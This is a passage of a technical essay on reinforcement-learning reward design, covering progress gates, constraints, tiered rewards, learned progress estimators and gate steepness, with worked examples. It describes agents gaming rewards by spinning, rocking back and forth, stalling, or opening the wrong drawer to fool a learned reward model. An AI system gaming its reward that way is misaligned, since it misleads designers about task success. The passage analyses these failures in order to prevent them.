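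*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* enforces safety limits with a graded form of termination, which multiplies the reward by 1 − δ when the robot breaks a limit. This is similar to a gate and weakens penalties in the same way.

### Requiring a minimum of progress

A designer can also make progress a requirement and let the training algorithm set its weight. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on a video-game character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time and staying out of lava 99 percent of the time. They first tried ordinary penalties, with seven possible weights each. Only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and navigated well. When they added a third requirement, not running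 out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

Roy and colleagues then specified the required frequencies directly. Each requirement has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the agent violates the requirement and falls once it complies. This worked well for single requirements. With five at once, the agent satisfied them all but never learned to reach the goal, which is another form of stalling. They fixed this by adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes.

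The multipliers can cause problems when a requirement is impossible to meet. Roy and colleagues set a requirement never to touch the ground, and its multiplier kept growing until performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that their sum could not exceed a fixed limit.

A threshold also lets the agent idle. Suppose the car must drive forward in at least 60 percent of steps. It can drive in exactly 60 percent and spin in the rest, which earns 0.6 × 1.30 + 0.4 × 1.90 = 1.54 per step, compared with 1.30 for driving all the time. Constraints are a better fit when the designer knows what rate is acceptable and does not mind if the agent does no more than that. They can also reduce tuning considerably. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained several legged robots to cross difficult terrain while tuning a single reward coefficient.

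### Beating a policy trained on the helper terms

Lee, Hong and Agrawal, in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, set the minimum by comparison with another policy. They separate the task reward, such as distance travelled, from the heuristic terms that help an agent learn. Their method, HEPO, trains one policy on the heuristic terms alone and a second on both kinds of reward. The second policy must do at least as well on the task as the first. If J is a policy's return on the task and H its return on the heuristic terms, the objective is

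maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is the policy trained on the heuristics. In practice, the second policy learns from the reward (1 + α)r + h, where r is the task reward and h the heuristic reward. The multiplier α rises when this policy falls behind on the task and drops when it is ahead. Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no extra data, although it does have two policies to train.

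Lee and colleagues compared several methods on 29 simulated robot tasks. They measured task reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a typical heuristic-only policy scores about 1.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic terms only | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum of both | 0.84 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

The low score for the task reward alone is another reason not to delete helper terms too freely. The score for shaping shows that its guarantee can be of little use when training is limited. But this was a harsh test of shaping, because Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, and it was not designed for that purpose.

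HEPO also worked well with hastily written rewards. Twelve graduate students each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm opening a cabinet. Across the twelve, HEPO scored 0.94, while training on the heuristics alone scored 0.44. HEPO did better with nine of the rewards. In two of the other three, the distance term had the wrong sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

HEPO protects against stalling less than these results might suggest. If the heuristic-only policy stands still, its task return is zero, so a second policy that also stands still meets the requirement, and nothing raises α. Lee and colleagues also offer no guarantee that it converges to the best policy. HEPO seems best suited to heuristics that already get the task done but have badly chosen weights.

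### Ranking states in tiers

Zhou and colleagues start again with a new reward. The designer sorts states into tiers, from worst to best, and every state in a tier gets the same reward. With three tiers (obstacles, background and goal), the rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle quantity is the return from wandering in the background forever, so reaching the goal is always better than wandering, and hitting an obstacle is always worse. Obstacles and goals must be absorbing, meaning the agent cannot leave them.

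Zhou and colleagues proved that the best policy under such a reward is Pareto-optimal. Here, that means no other policy does at least as well at reaching the goal early and avoiding obstacles over every length of time, and better over some. Ranking the three rewards in the right order does not guarantee this. Of 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below background and background below the goal, 90.5 percent led to policies that were not Pareto-optimal.

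With more tiers, the rewards are zero or negative and fall steeply from the top tier down. With γ = 0.9, the top four could be 0, −0.1, −1.1 and −11.1. Staying forever in the second tier from the top gives a total discounted reward of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, which is still better than the −1.1 for a single step in the tier below. An agent therefore always gets less reward by circling within a tier than by moving up at the first opportunity. Zhou and colleagues found that agents learned faster with tiers than with a step penalty or a shaped reward, in simple grids and in three environments where the agent saw only images.

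The steepness is also a limitation. Each additional tier multiplies the penalty by at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. In one of the image-based environments, using more than five tiers slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that scaling the rewards to between −1 and 0 made the top tiers almost indistinguishable. A comfort term would also be hard to add, since one large enough to matter in a low tier would outweigh the differences near the top. Tiers suit tasks with clear stages and a definite end, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching the exit.

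### Combining a gate with shaping

A designer who needs a gate to rule out spinning can still use shaping to guide the agent early in training. Adding the shaping term F to a gated reward doesn't change the best policy under that reward, because the theorem applies to any starting reward.

But F has to stay outside the bracket that the gate multiplies. Suppose a designer puts it inside, and the gate is 1 when a bicycle approaches the goal and 0 when the bicycle moves away. On the half of each circle where the bicycle approaches the goal, F adds 60 to the reward. On the other half, F should subtract 60, but the gate multiplies that loss by zero. The bicycle therefore gains 60 per lap, so riding in circles is rewarded again.

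## Choosing a progress measure that loops and pauses cannot satisfy

Whether a gate stops circling depends on its progress measure. A gate that opens whenever a bicycle approaches its goal is open for half of every lap, so a rider who circles still collects part of the reward for posture and comfort. The margin for error is small. In the three-car example, the forward driver collects 324 in 200 steps and arrives. The spinner's reward terms add up to 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4 per step, or 2,400 over 1,000 steps before gating, so the spinner earns more in total if its gate averages above 324/2,400, or 0.135.

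For a task that involves travel, a designer can choose among roughly seven measures:

- speed, as a fraction of a target speed
- speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading error, which is the angle between the direction the agent faces and the direction of the goal
- velocity toward the goal, or how fast the distance to the goal shrinks
- distance gained along a planned route
- net displacement divided by path length, over a recent window of time
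- new best progress, which counts a step only if it takes the agent further along the route than ever before in the episode
- the shortest path to the goal divided by the path the agent took, which scores a finished episode

The table compares them for an agent that moves at its target speed of 1 metre per second unless it is parked. The goal is far ahead on a straight road, and the window is 10 seconds. The spinner drives in a circle of radius 0.5 metres, and the wide loop has a radius of 30 metres. The back-and-forth agent drives 1 metre forward, then 1 metre in reverse, facing the goal throughout. The detour column covers a stretch where the only road round an obstacle leads directly away from the goal. Values are averages over time, once the agent has settled into its routine.

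| Measure | Parked | Spinning | Wide loop | Back and forth | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed × cosine of heading error | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Velocity toward the goal | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Distance gained along the route | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Net displacement ÷ path length | 0/0 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| New best progress along the route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
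| Shortest path ÷ path taken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that spins in place counts as parked in every row, unless the designer measures its speed by wheel rotation. The last row has zeros because agents that never arrive score nothing.

The table counts negative values as zero, because a negative gate would turn the comfort reward into a penalty. This is the main reason the spinner collects so much reward. On a circle, the velocity toward a distant goal follows a cosine, so the approach and the retreat cancel over a full lap. With the retreat set to zero, the average over a lap is 1/π, or about 0.32. At that rate the spinner collects about 764, more than twice as much as the forward driver.

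### Direction and distance

A progress measure needs to account for both speed and direction. Measuring speed without direction let OpenAI's boat circle its lagoon, and a reward for direction alone can be earned without moving. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot had to reach a position from which it could see a target. It also earned a reward for facing the target, which it exploited by turning towards the target and standing still.

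Multiplying speed by the cosine of the heading error rules out standing still, but an agent can face one way and move another. A legged robot that backs away from its goal, or sidesteps around it, can face the goal the whole time and keep the cosine at 1. It is therefore safer to measure the direction of movement than the direction the body faces. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation* (2022) multiplies the distance moved in a step by the cosine of the angle between that movement and the goal, which gives the distance travelled toward the goal. *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation* (2025) rewards simulated characters for moving toward a target but gives no extra reward for speeds above 1 metre per second. A gate needs a similar cap to stay at or below 1.

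The particle-robot reward subtracts for retreat but still has a loophole near the goal. Within a distance d of the goal, it multiplies each movement by d divided by the distance remaining after the step. Suppose d = 10. Moving from 4 units away to 3 adds 10/3, or 3.33, and moving back subtracts 10/4, or 2.50. Each round trip therefore gains 0.83.

The designer also has to decide how to measure distance to the goal. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group on navigation research advises against straight-line distance, because there can be a wall between an agent and a nearby goal. The group recommends the length of the shortest path through the environment. By that measure, an agent on the detour makes progress even while the road leads away from the goal. Distance along a planned route, such as the route completion in CaRL, has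 the same advantage. Both measures require a map or a route, which a robot exploring an unfamiliar building may not have.

### Net displacement over a window

An agent that loops travels a long way but ends up near where it started. The window measure detects this by comparing the path length L, which is the sum of the movements in the window, with the net displacement D, which is the straight-line distance from the first position to the last. Driving straight gives D/L = 1.

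Suppose the agent drives in a circle of radius R and turns through an angle θ, in radians, within the window. It travels L = Rθ. The straight line between the two ends of that arc has length D = 2R × |sin(θ/2)|. The radius cancels:

D/L = |sin(θ/2)| / (θ/2)

| Turn within the window | D/L |
|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0.90 |
| Half turn | 0.64 |
| Full turn | 0 |
| One and a half turns | 0.21 |
| Two turns | 0 |

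The ratio is zero only when the agent completes a whole number of turns within the window. At 1 metre per second, a 10-second window covers exactly one turn of a circle of radius 1.6 metres. On the 30-metre loop, the agent turns only 19 degrees in that time, so the ratio is 0.995. The measure also fails on some tighter loops. On a circle of radius 1.06 metres, the spinner completes one and a half turns in the window, which gives a ratio of 0.21. It still earns a reward of about 509, more than the forward driver's 324.

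To keep the ratio below the 0.135 threshold on every loop, the window has to cover about one and three quarter laps of the widest loop the agent might make. For a bicycle circling at a radius of 50 metres, that is about 550 metres. But a window that long also reduces the reward for correct riding. After a hairpin bend, the ratio falls steadily to 0 over half a window and takes another half window to recover, so the rider gets less than the full reward for about 550 metres after every hairpin.

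The parked agent has D = 0 and L = 0, and 0/0 has no value, so the programmer has to choose one. Choosing 1 is a serious mistake, though it can seem reasonable because an agent that has not moved has not wasted any movement. In the three-car example, the parked car would earn 1.0 for smoothness and the full bonus of 0.5 per step, or 1,500 over 1,000 steps. Adding the same small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction has the same effect. nuPlan does something similar on purpose with its two floors of 0.1 metres, but there the human driver's recording shows when there is a reason to wait.

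A better fix is to divide by the larger of L and L₀, where L₀ is the distance the agent would cover in the window at its target speed. A parked agent then scores 0/L₀ = 0. This also weakens another exploit, in which an agent that drives one full turn per window at full speed halves its speed, so that it turns only halfway round and raises its ratio from 0 to 0.64. With L₀ in the denominator, the ratio rises only to 0.32. Measuring the window in metres of travel would remove the incentive to slow down, but an agent that parked after a straight stretch would then keep its ratio of 1 while parked.

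Even with these repairs, the measure doesn't depend on where the goal is, so an agent that drives directly away from the goal scores 1. The window is therefore more useful as an extra factor alongside velocity toward the goal than as a replacement for it.

### Shortest path over path taken

Navigation researchers compare path lengths over whole episodes. Anderson and colleagues define SPL, short for success weighted by path length, as an average over N test episodes:

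SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it takes the shortest path but arrives only half the time. Success depends on where the agent is when it declares that it has finished, so it gets no credit for passing the goal on a loop. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key metric.

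SPL makes a poor gate, however. It can be calculated only after the episode ends, so it would have to multiply the whole episode's reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 per second for comfort and starts 600 metres from its goal. Driving straight there at 1 metre per second earns 600. Adding five laps of the loop, which has a 30-metre radius, raises the comfort total to about 1,542 but lowers SPL to 0.39, so the product is still 600 and the laps are not penalised. If the agent instead waits 1,000 seconds on the way, it adds 1,000 to its comfort total without lengthening its path, and finishes with 1,600. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticises SPL because pausing and pivoting do not lower the score.

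Any measure that uses path length also depends on how often the designer records the agent's position. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark for agents in the game Minecraft, records it about once per second. An agent that rocked forward and back between two recordings would seem not to have moved.

### Rocking back and forth

An agent sometimes has to back out of a dead end, and a penalty for moving away from the goal discourages this. Designers therefore often drop the penalty and keep the reward for getting closer. *HiRO-Nav* (2026) describes a reward of this type for training a robot to find a named object. A step that brings the robot closer earns the distance gained, and any other step earns 0. In addition, 0.01 is subtracted at every step, and finding the object earns 10. The robot can move 0.2 metres forward or back. Under that description, moving forward and back once earns 0.2 − 0.02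 = 0.18, so 56 repetitions earn slightly more than finding the object.

The description is probably just incomplete, because HiRO-Nav adopts its reward from *PoliFormer* (2024), which has one more condition. There, a step earns a distance reward only if it brings the agent closer than it has been at any earlier point in the episode. *ProcTHOR* (2022) gives the formula:

reward for distance = max(0, smallest distance so far − current distance)

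If an agent's distances from its target are 10, 9, 10, 9 and 8 metres, its four moves earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. Moving back and forth between 10 and 9 metres earns nothing after the first move, because the agent earns reward only when it gets closer to the target than it has been before. *GridToPix* (2021) describes the same rule in a task where agents move a piece of furniture to a target.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) uses a related rule for agents that move between street-level panoramas. An agent can earn early rewards once it is within 200 metres of its goal. It earns each panorama's reward only once, and only while getting closer, because otherwise it might keep collecting rewards around the goal instead of going there. A longer path through more panoramas can still earn slightly more than a short one.

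Another option is to keep the penalty for retreat. *OVRL-V2* (2023) rewards a robot near its goal for turning to face it. The reward uses signed changes in the angle, so the robot loses everything it gained by turning if it leaves the goal area. Signed changes make rocking back and forth worthless, but they don't always prevent it. *Think before Go* (2026) describes agents with a signed distance reward that fall into short oscillations, turning left and right or backtracking, when they explore ambiguous corridors or take a wrong turn. These agents seem to be lost rather than exploiting the reward. A gate cuts off negative changes anyway, so new best progress suits a gate better than signed changes do.

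New best progress also limits how much the agent can collect. Suppose g is the new ground covered in a step divided by the ground the agent would cover in a step at its target speed, capped at 1. If the route takes 200 steps at that speed, the values of g add up to at most 200, however long the episode lasts. An agent that moves at half speed gets g = 0.5 for twice as many steps, which adds up to the same total, so the incentive to hurry has to come from the discount factor or from a speed term in the bracket.

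### Long detours and the agent's memory

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) tested a reward for new best progress on levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games. Their benchmark's reward follows the player's horizontal position, so moving right earns reward and moving left loses it. For training, they rewarded only increases in the furthest position reached, which they say gave a "sizable performance boost".

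The same benchmark has a level where the player must go left for a long stretch before continuing right. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back past the earlier best position. At about 15 steps per second, a whole-reward gate would stay closed for 300 to 450 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of that stretch is worth only 1 to 5 percent of its full value when the player has to turn back. Nichol and colleagues point out that the modified reward still contains no information about when to go backwards. Measuring progress along the level's actual path would solve this, because moving left would then count as progress.

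New best progress also makes the reward depend on the past. Suppose two agents are each 60 metres from their goals. The first has already been within 50 metres, while the second has never been closer than it is now. If both move one metre forward, only the second earns a reward. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and action determine the expected reward, but an agent that observes only its position cannot tell these two situations apart.

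*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to restore this assumption. To train an agent on the maximum of a series of values rather than their sum, the designer keeps a running maximum h and gives a reward of max(0, value − h) at each step. These rewards add up to the maximum. If the agent also observes h, the problem becomes an ordinary one, and standard algorithms keep their guarantees. *To the Max* (2024) also concludes that the best action depends on the highest reward so far as well as on the current state.

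For a progress gate, this means adding one number, the agent's best progress so far, to its observations. A policy with a memory of the episode may be able to infer this number. PoliFormer's policy, for example, can use everything the agent has observed since the episode began. Agents can sometimes improve without being given the number, as the Sonic agents did even though they observed only the game's screen.

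### Steps that the agent cannot undo

Some tasks consist of stages, and progress means finishing one. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal measure for such tasks. The designer writes the task in a logical language, and software converts it into a finite automaton, a diagram of stages with arrows for the possible moves between them. Each stage q has a distance d(q) from completion. The progress made in moving from stage q to stage q′ is

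max(0, d(q) − d(q′)) if no path leads from q′ back to q, and 0 otherwise

An agent never earns progress on a cycle, because every move in a cycle has a way back. In one example, a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order and avoid a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag and 0 with both, so each flag earns 1. The robot cannot uncollect a flag, and walking in circles earns nothing. The agent observes its current stage along with its surroundings, which provides the memory the measure requires.

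Discounting can still give a policy that half-finishes the task a higher return than one that completes it. In the same example, γ is 0.9 and an episode lasts 25 steps. One policy takes the blue flag in 10 steps and then has too little time for the orange one, for a return of 0.9⁹, or 0.39. Another takes the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue flag 4 steps later, for a return of 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or 0.34. With γ = 0.99, the policy that completes the task has the higher return, 1.69 compared with 0.91.

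Kwon and colleagues deal with this during training. If the success rate stays too low, they find the most advanced stage the current best policy reaches, and increase the distance of that stage and every stage at least as far from completion. Stages closer to completion keep their distances. In the example, the distance with one flag rises from 1 to 101, and the distance at the start from 2 to 102. By the formula above, the second flag is now worth 101. The return from completing the task rises to about 13.9, while the return from the half-finished attempt stays at 0.39.

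If this measure were used as a gate, it would be open on only two of the twenty steps, so the robot's posture on the other eighteen would not affect its reward. It would work better as an added reward, or as a gate that stays open for a limited time after each stage.

### Learned progress estimates

Opening a drawer or folding a shirt involves no route to measure. Robotics researchers have therefore built models that estimate progress, usually from camera images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, survey four ways of building them:

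- An existing image-and-text model scores how well the current view matches a description of the goal, without further training.
- A model learns from successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion, or from pairs of examples ranked by progress.
- Researchers train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, on explicit questions about progress.
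- A language model writes a program that calculates progress from positions and other data.

Assuming that later frames show more progress is risky for a gate, because waiting, searching and careful alignment take time without moving the task forward. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests on smooth, successful demonstrations cannot show whether a model has learned to recognise progress or only elapsed time. In the worst case, the estimate would keep rising while a robot stalled. Memory is another weak point, because picking up the second of several objects looks much like picking up the first.

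*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. Human annotators divided the demonstrations into steps, and the model learned to compare views from before and after a movement. It scores a gain as a share of the remaining progress and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a gain of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and going back is a loss of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Using these raw scores as a reward would therefore reward a robot for moving back and forth between the two states. Tan and colleagues avoid this by converting each score back into a change in total progress, which is +0.2 one way and −0.2 the other.

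They also documented a case of stalling. If the reward at each step is simply the change in estimated progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and progress starts at 0, the discounted return works out as

(1 − γ) × (Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

The robot can therefore earn reward by holding a high progress level. Suppose it has inserted a part 80 percent of the way, and pushing further succeeds 70 percent of the time but otherwise ruins the attempt. Holding still keeps 0.8, while pushing gives 0.7 on average. When Tan and colleagues removed their safeguard against this on three real-robot tasks, the robots reached "good-enough" states and stopped there. They succeeded 41.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.0 percent with the full method.

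The safeguard is a reward of 1 for completing the task, plus potential-based shaping. Pushing is then worth 0.7 more than holding still. But the task counts as complete when the same model's estimate reaches 0.95, so the safeguard does not protect against a wrong estimate. Tan and colleagues offer an optional check for wrong estimates, which compares an estimate made from the starting view with one made from the goal view. When the two disagree, the recorded progress barely changes.

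Multiplying rewards by the level of progress would probably make stalling worse, since a robot at 0.8 would collect 80 percent of every posture and comfort term while it held still. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus that resembles a gate but has this weakness. It scores progress by how closely an image matches a text description of the goal, and multiplies a bonus for being near completion by 1 plus the latest increase in that score. With the default settings, a robot that stands still at a score of 0.8 gets a bonus of about 0.37 at every step, and an increase of 0.05 raises it only to 0.38. Multiplying by the increase alone would remove the bonus for standing still, but it would reward rocking back and forth, because the formula ignores decreases.

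Other methods use a learned estimate more cautiously. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write the progress function, sorts the function's output into bins, and rewards the robot in proportion to 1/√n for its nth visit to a bin. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first, so repeating the same motion earns less and less. On 20 simulated two-handed tasks, this method succeeded 59 percent of the time on average, and it worked better than using the progress estimate directly as the reward. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) instead trains its estimator to give low, uncertain scores on the robot's own attempts, where it might otherwise be overconfident. This may also lower the scores of attempts that go well.

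The clearest evidence that robots exploit learned estimates comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, rewarding it with scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

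Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards its estimate of progress at every step, had the same problem, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 points. On a real robot arm, these failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer. In one version of a block-stacking task, the robot stacked the wrong object 20 percent of the time before training and 69 percent after.

Most of the starting policy's attempts accomplish little, and Robometer gives them low scores. It scores opening any drawer as progress, although on average it does not score the wrong drawer above the right one in these attempts. Training therefore replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A gate built on such an estimate would let the reward through for both, and a designer who watched only the success rate would see it rise and miss the wrong-drawer failures.

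Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labelled examples. They redraw each recorded attempt so that every object the instruction doesn't mention stays where it started, then score the attempt again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress, because the redrawn images show that drawer in its original position. With these scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. The method suits training in simulation, where software can redraw the scene.

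## Setting the gate's steepness so that learning can begin

A closed gate removes the reward for idling, but it can also remove everything an untrained agent could learn from. Write the gated reward as r = g × q, where q is the sum of the terms in the bracket. By the product rule of calculus, a small change in the policy changes the reward by

∇r = g∇q + q∇g

where ∇ stands for the rate of change as training adjusts the policy. The first part is what the agent can learn about posture, comfort and the other terms in the bracket. The second part is what it can learn about progress.

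The beginner in the three-car example had a gate of 0.3, so it gained a little reward by driving more smoothly. With a gate of 0, the same improvement would add nothing. The beginner could still learn to make progress, because raising g would earn reward from its other terms. But if q is also zero, as it might be for a robot lying on the floor, getting up alone earns nothing, and neither does shuffling forward alone. The robot has to improve at both together, and a gain of 0.1 in each earns only 0.01.

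Most training algorithms try actions and favour the ones that earned more than expected, without differentiating the reward. When every attempt earns zero, they favour none. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which a language model with 32 billion parameters made eight attempts at each competition maths problem, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On about 70 percent of the training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the average reward on the other steps was 0.48.

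### Why more factors make it worse

With several factors, the signal for improving one is the product of all the others. The table shows this for a product of k factors that all equal 0.5. The last column gives the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes every factor if the factors are instead pass-or-fail checks, each with an independent 50 percent chance of success.

| Factors | Signal for improving one factor | Chance of any reward in eight attempts |
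|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.8% |

The signal is too weak mainly for untrained agents. If ten factors are all 0.9, the signal for improving one of them is still 0.39. An untrained agent's weaker signal can get lost in the noise of training, which may partly explain why the CaRL reward did worse than an additive one with small mini-batches. The same multiplication applies to rules that reward a language model only when it passes every check at once.

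The geometric mean that Mysore and colleagues used for their drone avoids this shrinkage when the factors rise together. Five factors at 0.5 have a product of 0.03 but a geometric mean of 0.5, and a small improvement in one of them raises the mean by a fifth as much, as in an ordinary average. But without the small constant they added, a single factor at zero still makes the mean zero, however high the others are.

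### Choosing a shape

The progress measure p runs from 0 to 1. The designer has to choose how the gate g rises with p. The table gives the gate's value for seven shapes.

| Gate | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S-curve centred on 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Linear, p | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |
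| Power, p² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Power, √p | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Saturating, tanh(3p) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Linear with a floor of 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1 |

A hard threshold gives the agent no slope to follow on either side. Below the threshold, the agent earns something only if random variation carries it across. If a beginner's progress varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 lets through about 16 percent of its attempts, which is plenty to learn from, but a threshold of 0.5 lets through only about one in 30,000. Above the threshold, the gate does not reward further progress, as with nuPlan's progress multiplier.

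An S-curve is a soft threshold, but it helps only an agent that is already near the middle of the curve. The curve in the table has a slope of about 0.07 at p = 0, compared with 1 for the linear gate, so an agent that has barely moved gets almost as little signal from it as from the hard threshold.

A linear gate rewards each gain in progress equally and is probably the sensible choice without a reason to prefer another. Squaring it rewards late gains more than early ones. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.03 to the gate, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. A square root rewards early gains more, and a saturating gate does so even more strongly, reaching 0.72 by p = 0.3 and adding only 0.05 over the last 40 percent of the way. Saturation makes sense for quantities the agent needs only up to a certain level, such as grip force, but applied to progress itself, it gives the agent little reason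 to finish.

A steep power reduces the reward for circling, since an agent on a circle moves directly towards its goal only briefly on each lap, but it cannot repair a poor progress measure. With velocity towards the goal as the gate, the spinner in the three-car example earned about 764 in total and the forward driver 324. Squaring the gate lowers the spinner's total to 600, but it also lowers the forward driver's to 292, because the forward driver's gate is only 0.9. The fourth power gives 450 and 236, so the spinner still earns nearly twice as much, and this is about the best ratio that any power achieves. Higher powers reduce the forward driver's reward proportionally more than the spinner's. Taking the square root instead raises the spinner's total to about 915.

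### The floor in the walker task

A floor f changes the gate from p to f + (1 − f)p, so that the gate never closes completely. The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks that Tassa and colleagues released in 2018, has a well-known example. Its two-legged walker earns a standing reward, based on the height and angle of its torso, multiplied by a movement factor:

reward = stand × (5 × move + 1)/6

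Here "move" rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at the target speed, which is 1 metre per second for the walking task and 8 for the running task. A walker that stands still keeps one sixth of the standing reward, or about 167 out of a possible 1,000 over a 1,000-step episode.

The floor gives a walker on the ground something to learn, because getting up would otherwise earn nothing until the walker also moved forward. Getting up now earns a sixth of the standing reward, and the walker can then raise its reward sixfold by picking up speed.

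The drawback of a floor is that it leaves a small reward for stalling. For the one-legged hopper, a linear gate with a floor of one sixth lowers the return for balancing on the spot from 100 to 16.7, and hopping at full speed earns more than balancing after 9 steps instead of 69. With no floor, hopping earns more from the first step.

A floor of one sixth is harmless for the walker because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the walker does. It can be too high in a task that ends on arrival. In the three-car example, the spinner's terms add up to 2.4 per step, so a floor of one sixth gives it 0.4 per step, or 400 over 1,000 steps. The forward driver gets 1.65 per step and arrives after 200 steps, for a total of 330, so training would again favour spinning. The floor has to be below about 0.137 for the forward driver to get the higher total, and a designer should want a good margin below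 that. A floor of 0.05 gives totals of 326 for driving forward and 120 for spinning.

### Evidence on hard and soft gates

Two experiments on language models seem to disagree about whether a gate should be hard or soft.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted to stop models from writing ever longer responses as training went on. They used GRPO, a standard training method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Their method, GR3, multiplies the task reward R by a brevity factor S:

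S = 1/(1 + α × length/average length in the group)

The coefficient α sets the steepness. With α = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60 percent.

In this design the task reward acts as the gate, and brevity is the quality behind it. Li and colleagues show that the difference between a response's reward and the group's average is

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS

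where μ_R and μ_S are the group averages of R and S, and σ_RS is their covariance. The first two parts match the product rule. A poor response has R near 0, so it gains almost nothing by being short. When Li and colleagues added a brevity term to the reward instead, the models quickly shortened their responses and did worse at the task, whatever weight the term had. With multiplication, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.1 percent on the 2024 AIME, a high-school maths competition, using an average of 7,923 tokens (word fragments) per response. Plain GRPO scored 57.1 percent and used 11,079.

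They then tried a hard gate, which adds the penalty S − 1 only if R exceeds a threshold. When R can only be 0 or 1, this is identical to multiplying. The two differ when R is continuous, as in chat training, where a second model scores each response. In that setting, every threshold they tried led to a lower task reward than plain GRPO and to responses shorter than the original model's. They show this with training curves but report no benchmark scores. They attribute the results to the sudden jump at the threshold.

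That jump can leave a better response with a lower reward than a worse one. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.33, a response of average length that scores 0.49 falls below the threshold and keeps its 0.49, while one of the same length that scores 0.51 incurs the penalty of 0.25 and ends up with 0.26. Multiplication would give them 0.37 and 0.38, in the right order. The chat runs used a far smaller α, so only responses with nearly equal scores would have switched order, but GRPO rescales the differences within each group and can magnify small ones.

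The opposite result comes from Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, who trained models on maths problems with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. Another language model judged whether each proof was correct and rated the quality of the reasoning, p, from 1 to 5. The reward was

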